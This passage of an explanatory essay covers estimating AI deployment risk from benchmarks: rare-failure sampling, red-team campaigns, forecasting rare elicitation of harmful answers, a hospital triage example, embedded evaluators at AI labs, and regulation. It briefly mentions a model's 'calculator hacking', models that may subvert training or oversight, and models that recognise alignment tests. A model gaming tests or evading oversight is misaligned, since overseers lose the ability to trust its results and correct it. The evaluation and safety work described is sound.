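Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 asks about medicine doses, and a model gives dangerous advice in 1% of those and never elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 100 questions on doses and has a 37% chance of showing no failure. If the testers instead collect 10,000 dose questions, they should find about 100 failures. That puts the rate within the group at 1%, give or take 0.2 points, and the overall rate at

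$$0.001\times 1\% = 1\text{ in }100{,}000.$$

Random sampling would need about 10 million conversations for the same precision.

Oversampling dose questions reduces the number of tests needed only if the model never fails on other questions. Suppose the testers don't know where the failures are, and get 3,000 clean results on dose questions and 3,000 on everything else. The first set limits the contribution from dose questions to about 1 in a million. The second limits the contribution from everything else to about 1 in 1,000, so the bound on the overall rate is hardly better than if they had ignored dose questions. Oversampling gives a precise estimate for a danger that testers have already identified, but before GPT-5.1, nobody would have thought to oversample requests that might lead to calculator hacking.

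The method also needs the group's true share of real traffic and test cases that resemble the real ones, and both can be hard to get. If an automatic filter finds only half of the dose questions in real traffic, the testers will underestimate the share by half. Dose questions that experts write for a test may be clearer, or trickier, than those that patients ask.

A skilled attacker can also extract more evidence from each attempt. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to shift the odds that far, with rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure reduces the odds by only a third. The success rate that developers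 usually report is therefore not enough to interpret a failed attack. They would also have to try the campaign on a model known to be unsafe and on an acceptable one, and few have published such results. (A campaign in which an expert adapts each of 100 attempts to the last counts as one trial here, not 100.)

### Extrapolating from near misses

A model can pass every query in a test and still have a small chance of failing some of them. It may refuse a request 999 times in 1,000 and comply once, so a single refusal doesn't show that it will always refuse. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this chance of failure for each query and uses the highest values to forecast failures across many more queries.

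They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Write $v(n)$ for the value that only one query in $n$ reaches. The method assumes that, for large $n$,

$$-\ln v(n) = c\,n^{-k},$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants. In other words, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies $-\ln v$ by the same factor. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues fit the constants to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

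For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-4}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-3}$. The exponent shrinks from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. If the pattern continues, the probability is at least $10^{-2.25}$, or 0.6%, for one query in 10,000, and at least $10^{-1.69}$, or 2%, for one in 100,000. A developer could thus use a test of 1,000 queries that produced no harmful answer to estimate the risk of one in a much larger deployment.

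To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The average error was about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have been far off, although most of the probabilities were tiny and the average absolute difference was below 2 percentage points. The method was less likely to give false reassurance than a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. It forecast too low a value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

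The advantage was larger for a second kind of forecast, which predicted how often a query would exceed a high elicitation probability that almost no queries had reached in the test. The average error was a factor of six to seven, compared with more than 2,000 for the simpler method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little computation to get from the model's internals. Real harmful answers can take many forms, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The method reduces the number of distinct queries needed, but it can still require a very large number of answers. Another test used multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown.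 When no sampled prompt had yet made the model favour the bad option, the method's average error was 14 percentage points, a modest improvement on the simpler method's 18.

The forecast assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the two sets differed only in the number of queries. The forecast also assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the data. Suppose 1 query in 10,000 belongs to a kind on which the model always fails. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them, and the ten highest scores from the other queries carry no information about that kind. The experiments covered increases in the number of queries of up to about a thousandfold, on models that are now old, so a forecast for billions of requests to a current model would go well beyond them.

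Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecasts after release, using the highest elicitation probabilities in live traffic. The queries would then come from deployment, and developers could check each forecast against later traffic and refit the curve when the forecast was wrong.

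## What must be known about the model and the setting

Estimating deployment risk from a benchmark score also requires facts about the product and where it is used. The camera calculation needed the share of night images, the sepsis model needed an alert threshold, and the estimate for dangerous medical advice needed the share of real conversations that ask about doses. The table lists the facts that most estimates need, first for the model and then for the setting.

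| Fact | What it fixes in the estimate | What stays unknown without it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Which product the test result belongs to | Whether the result applies to the product on sale | Developer |
| Training data and their overlap with the test | Whether the benchmark risk $R_P$ is too low | How the model does on cases it has never seen | Developer |
| Decision threshold | The balance between misses and false alarms | Both error rates, even if the AUC is known | Developer sets it, customer may change it |
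| Surrounding filters and tools | The system whose risk is being estimated | The effect of anything added or removed after the test | Developer and installer |
| Confidence outputs | Whether a new threshold or a label-free estimate is possible | Which answers need a second look | Developer, who may not release them |
| Operational design domain | The limits of the deployment distribution $Q$ | The share of inputs that nobody tested | Customer and developer together |
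| Sample of real inputs | The weights on each kind of test case | The size of the data gap and the missing kinds | Customer |
| Frequency of each outcome | The number of misses and false alarms | How many alerts will be correct | Customer |
| Cost of each error | The loss $L$ | Whether fewer errors means less harm | Customer and the people affected |
| Threat model | How attackers will change $Q$ | The failure rate once someone looks for weaknesses | Customer's security staff, in part |
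| Human checks | The step from a model's error to actual harm | How many errors people catch or add | Customer, and only after use begins |
| Rate of change | How long the estimate lasts | When to test again | Customer for the setting, developer for updates |

The overlap between training and test data can matter more than it seems. Suppose 30% of the test cases were also in the training data, and the model gets 99% of those right but only 85% of the others. The measured accuracy is

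$$0.3\times 99\% + 0.7\times 85\% = 89.2\%,$$

which is 4 points too high for a customer whose cases are all new. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, list undisclosed training data and unstable version numbering among the reasons that other people can't reproduce AI evaluations.

The version also has to include whatever surrounds the model, which OpenAI calls the "harness". OpenAI notes that the harness can change how a system uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. For example, a hospital might use a language model to summarise patients' notes before they go to a diagnostic system. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) cites a study of 100 emergency-department visits in which 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained invented details and 47% left out something clinically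 relevant. The average potential harm was low, and newer models may well do better. Still, a diagnostic system tested on the original notes would now receive different inputs, even though its version number hadn't changed.

### Operational design domain

The operational design domain is the set of stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. The term comes from automated driving, where the conditions include road type, speed, weather and time of day. In a risk estimate, this domain determines which inputs belong to $Q$.

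At the camera site, 5% of images show fog. Nobody had tested the model in fog, which left 5 points of the error rate unresolved. If the owner excludes fog from the operational design domain and installs a sensor that turns the classifier off for nine in ten foggy images, the foggy images it still classifies make up only 0.5% of all images, and the unresolved range shrinks to 0.5 points. Someone then has to watch the site during the other 4.5%. If the owner only wrote "not for use in fog" in the manual, the range would stay at 5 points. Mukundan and colleagues similarly note that limits stated only in technical documentation may have little effect on how people use a system.

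A narrow domain is easier to test. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) compares a cleaning robot in an apartment with one in a park, which must handle weather, seasons and uneven ground. General-purpose chatbots are the extreme case, since users can type anything. Mukundan and colleagues think it may still be possible to describe the inputs defensibly when the workflow is bounded. A clinic that uses a language model only to sort appointment requests could probably describe its inputs this way.

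### A hospital buys a triage model

A triage model helps emergency staff decide which patients to treat first. The EU AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use of AI. In this invented case, the model reads a patient's age, vital signs and the nurse's notes on arrival, and flags patients it predicts are urgent. A patient counts as urgent if the hospital's records show that they needed intensive care, emergency surgery or another immediate treatment.

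The vendor tested the model on visits to three city hospitals, and it flagged 92% of urgent patients and 15% of the others. The buyer is a fourth hospital with 50,000 adult visits a year.

| Fact | What the hospital knows |
|---|---|
| Exact version | 4.2, the same as in the vendor's test |
| Training data | Earlier visits to the three hospitals in the vendor's test; some patients may appear in both |
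| Decision threshold | The model flags a patient at a score of 0.3 or more |
| Filters and tools | A separate program extracts symptoms from the notes |
| Confidence outputs | A score from 0 to 1, which nobody has calibrated at this hospital |
| Operational design domain | Adults with complete vital signs; 6% of urgent adults don't have them in time |
| Sample of real inputs | 600 of last year's visits, half of them urgent |
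| Frequency of each outcome | 5% of adult visits are urgent, compared with 10% in the vendor's test |
| Cost of each error | Senior doctors consider one missed urgent patient as bad as 50 false alarms |
| Threat model | Patients might learn which symptoms get them seen sooner; nobody has tested this |
| Human checks | A nurse rates every patient; nobody knows how a flag would affect the rating |
| Rate of change | Two software updates a year, and a new ambulance contract in spring |

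The hospital runs the complete product, including the program that reads the notes, on its 600 past visits. This is a local validation. The model misses 45 of the 300 urgent patients (15%, with a 95% interval of 11.4% to 19.5%) and wrongly flags 36 of the 300 others (12%, interval 8.8% to 16.2%). The 15% is nearly twice the vendor's figure of 8%. Because half of the sample is urgent, the hospital has to reweight the results to its real mix. Per 1,000 adult visits with complete vital signs, that gives

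$$50\times 15\% = 7.5 \text{ missed patients}, \qquad 950\times 12\% = 114 \text{ false alarms}.$$

About 27% of the flags would be correct, compared with 41% in the vendor's test, mainly because urgent patients are rarer here.

The records also show that nurses rated 48 of the same 300 urgent patients, or 16%, too low. If the model replaced the nurses' judgement, the hospital could expect to miss about as many patients as it does now. It would do better to use the model as a second check that can raise a patient's priority but never lower it. The model flagged 24 of the 48 patients whom nurses had rated too low, so the two together would have missed 24, or 8%. That is 4 fewer missed patients per 1,000 visits. By the doctors' own weighting, they would accept up to 200 false alarms for that reduction, and the second check would add 114.

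That calculation assumes that nurses keep rating patients as carefully as before. If they relied on the flag completely, the hospital would miss the same 15% that the model misses. The gain would shrink to half a patient per 1,000 visits, which would justify 25 false alarms but not 114. Past records can't show where the miss rate would fall between 8% and 15%.

Mukundan and colleagues propose a test for situations like this, which is to ask whether the same action remains justified under every possibility that the evidence leaves open. Here it doesn't, so the hospital can't yet justify permanent use. It can justify a trial, and the claim it can defend is roughly this:

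> On last year's adult patients with complete vital signs, version 4.2 at a threshold of 0.3 would have flagged between 81% and 89% of urgent patients and between 9% and 16% of the others. It would have flagged about half of the urgent patients whom nurses rated too low. This supports a trial in which nurses record their own rating before they see the flag, and a flag can only raise a patient's priority.

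Recording the nurse's rating first keeps the check independent and produces the missing data. The claim doesn't cover children, the next software update or patients without complete vital signs. For that last group, the screen should show "not assessed", because the lack of a flag could wrongly reassure a nurse. The records also wrongly count urgent patients as non-urgent if nobody recognised the urgency, as happened with untreated sepsis.

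### Results that don't join up

The model misses 15% of urgent patients and nurses miss 16%. The hospital could have multiplied these rates, without collecting new data, and estimated that only 2.4% of urgent patients would get past both. Its records show that 8% do, more than three times as many. The two rates are sound, but multiplying them assumes that the model's misses are independent of the nurses' misses, and the patients who are hard for the model are often hard for nurses as well.

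Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, studies this problem in general. Let $C_1$ be an inference from a benchmark to a product's performance, and $C_2$ an inference from the product's performance to what happens when people use it. Reynolds's principle is

$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1)\wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2)\;\not\Rightarrow\;\mathrm{Warr}(C_2\circ C_1),$$

where Warr means that the evidence is good enough for the intended use. In words, good evidence for each step doesn't guarantee good evidence for the two steps together.

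Reynolds recommends comparing the end of one study with the start of the next on five points: the object tested, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Suppose the vendor also cites a study in which flagged patients saw a doctor 20 minutes sooner. If that study used version 3 at a children's hospital, it differs from the benchmark in object and population, and the two can't form a chain without further evidence. Even if all five points match, the errors may depend on each other, as the model's and the nurses' errors do.

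A shared label can hide such a mismatch. Reynolds gives the example of legal research tools, which vendors advertised as free of hallucinations because of their design. A later preregistered evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

Existing theories of test validity already require evidence for every assumption in an argument, so one could object that this adds nothing to them. Reynolds largely accepts this, and claims only to have made the assumptions between studies easier to find. That seems useful for AI products, since the studies often come from different organisations that never compared their definitions. Reynolds also notes that a local study can replace a benchmark instead of extending it, as the hospital's 600 visits do. The claim above would be just as strong without the vendor's benchmark, and that benchmark's possible overlap with the training data no longer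 matters much.

### Who holds which facts

A hospital without the staff to run such a test has to rely on information from others. The vendor has the training data and the version history, but usually doesn't know how many of the hospital's patients are urgent or what its nurses do with a flag. Tan and colleagues point out that companies offering machine learning as a platform may have no access to customer data, and so can't detect whether a customer's use is causing harm. The hospital sees its patients but not the training data, and a regulator, researcher or patient normally has access to neither kind of information.

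The division is less clear for products that use a general-purpose model. One company may train the model, another may build a triage product on it, and the hospital may then adjust the instructions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that there is no standard way to list what such a system depends on or who is responsible for each connection. If the first company updates its model, the hospital's test results may stop applying without anyone at the hospital knowing.

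Model cards and datasheets are the usual way to pass on these facts. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document that gives a model's version, intended uses, training and test data, decision thresholds and results for different groups. Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet in 2018 to record who collected a dataset and how, who labelled it, and what is missing.

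A good model card would fill in most of the first five rows of the table. It can't fill in the rest, because its writer doesn't know each customer's case mix or costs. A datasheet for the hospital's own 600 visits would help the next buyer more, if that buyer had similar patients. These documents are often incomplete. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* says their adoption is uneven and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse a system.

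### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, two AI companies gave outside evaluators a closer look at facts that documents leave out. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had made the case for this in September. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is not enough, because some of the worst failures may occur while a company uses a model internally before release, and many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

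Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It had more control over an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based on a single internal document. Anthropic could have blocked that review entirely, but it removed nothing.

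Under the new arrangement, METR saw more information than before, but there was also more that it couldn't publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR was allowed to say so, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

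Readers therefore know that a gap exists but can't judge what is in it. The chair of a UK House of Commons committee asked for the full version. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. This seems a fair answer to White's objection, since the committee could check the evidence without giving it to competitors.

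OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms vary:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own training or oversight. Apollo may explain publicly what limited its work.
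- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks from early December, during which its staff will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. They will see at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but they may publish results only on released models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that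 it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

Evaluators in these programmes can learn a lot about risks inside the AI companies, because they can observe both the model and where it is used. Their work helps much less with an estimate for the hospital. An assessor at OpenAI might discover that a model can easily recognise an alignment test, which would help every customer interpret the results. But the assessor still wouldn't know how many of the hospital's patients are urgent or whether its nurses defer to the flag.

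### What the rules require

Several laws and standards require some of the facts in the table. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets the most detailed legal duties, and four of its articles on high-risk systems directly concern the data gap.

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, as far as that purpose requires. As Mukundan and colleagues note, the article also addresses the assumptions developers make about what their data measure. It sets no test for "sufficiently", and a vendor whose intended purpose is "emergency departments" could satisfy the article with data quite unlike a particular hospital's.

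**Article 13** requires the vendor to supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy to expect, and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also specify the input data and give results for particular groups. They would give the hospital much of what a model card contains. However, the vendor doesn't have to measure accuracy at each customer's site, and the instructions can't include circumstances the vendor hasn't foreseen.

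Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors in its environment and must resist attempts to manipulate it. The article doesn't quantify "appropriate" or specify a threat model. By contrast, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites a figure from US aviation, where failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

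Article 72 requires vendors to monitor their systems after sale by collecting and analysing performance data, which may come from customers. This article is the most likely to reveal a risk gap, but only if someone finds out the correct answers for the cases the system handled. If a hospital sends back the system's flags without the outcomes, the vendor gets unlabelled data and can't determine the error rate from it without an assumption about what has changed.

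The Act as adopted applies these duties from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, including triage, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. The postponement takes effect only through an amending law, so a buyer needs to check the current consolidated text before relying on these articles.

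In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, and to document the limits on generalising beyond the conditions in which they developed it (MEASURE 2.5). It also asks them to measure performance in conditions similar to those of deployment (MEASURE 2.3) and to document the settings where they expect people to use the system (MAP 1.1). According to Mukundan and colleagues, NIST's playbook for the framework also recommends consulting experts in the field and responding when people use a system outside the conditions in which it was tested. Together these items cover most of the setting side of the table, but each organisation decides how similar the conditions must be.

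ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers accidents that happen although nothing has broken, for instance because a camera can't recognise a pedestrian in low sun. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, look for unknown ones, and keep watching for them once the vehicles are on the road. Fog that nobody has thought of counts as an unknown hazardous scenario, so the standard treats missing kinds of input as a problem in their own right, which a requirement for representative data doesn't quite do. But developers choose their own targets for acceptable risk, and they can't prove that few unknown scenarios remain. The standard also leaves attacks and broken components to other standards.

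None of these rules requires anyone to combine the facts into an estimate for one site. Mukundan and colleagues propose a "Validity Case" to fill this gap. For each claim that will support a decision, an institution would have to set out:

- the people and setting the claim is about
- the evidence that the data measure what the claim says they do
- the reasons that the evidence applies locally
- the uses it allows
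- the changes that would require a new test
- the person who can suspend use.

The vendor would supply evidence of what the system can do, and the hospital would have to justify using it there. If the evidence fell short, the hospital would have to narrow the use, collect more evidence or stop relying on the output. This approach fits the triage case well, but Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown it works in practice. They also warn that a completed template alone provides no assurance.

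### The cost of knowing

Collecting all twelve facts for every product at every site would be expensive. Some of them also involve private data, such as the medical records that make up a sample of real inputs to a triage model. Vendors have trade secrets to protect, and a detailed threat model could help an attacker.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines useful access as access that avoids an unacceptable loss of privacy, and it lists how to share datasets and user logs with outsiders among the unsolved problems. WildChat avoids part of the privacy problem because its users agreed to publication.

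Often, though, the hospital can keep the records, run the test on its own computers and send the vendor four numbers: 45 misses among 300 urgent patients and 36 false alarms among 300 others. A regulator could check the calculation without seeing any names. This works less well for small groups, since a row for patients over 95 from one village might identify somebody. Privacy can also conflict with fairness. Tan and colleagues note that it may be difficult to tell whether a system harms a vulnerable group unless somebody records who belongs to it. Article 10 of the EU AI Act allows vendors, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias.

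The cost objection is strongest against a rule that demands every fact in equal detail. Mukundan and colleagues would make the review stricter with greater possible harm and greater doubt about the evidence, and would let customers share a vendor's evidence on points that don't vary between sites. Tan and colleagues give the example of an essay-scoring system whose slight inaccuracy does little harm on ungraded homework but could decide a student's future in a national exam.

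A buyer can also ask which missing fact might change the decision. Full disclosure of the training data would change little for the hospital, because its local test already used local patients. The nurses' response to the flag could reverse the decision, and measuring it takes only one extra entry per patient during the trial. A small clinic that can't run a local test would have to rely on the vendor's benchmark, so the origin of the training data and their overlap with the benchmark data would be among the first things to ask about.
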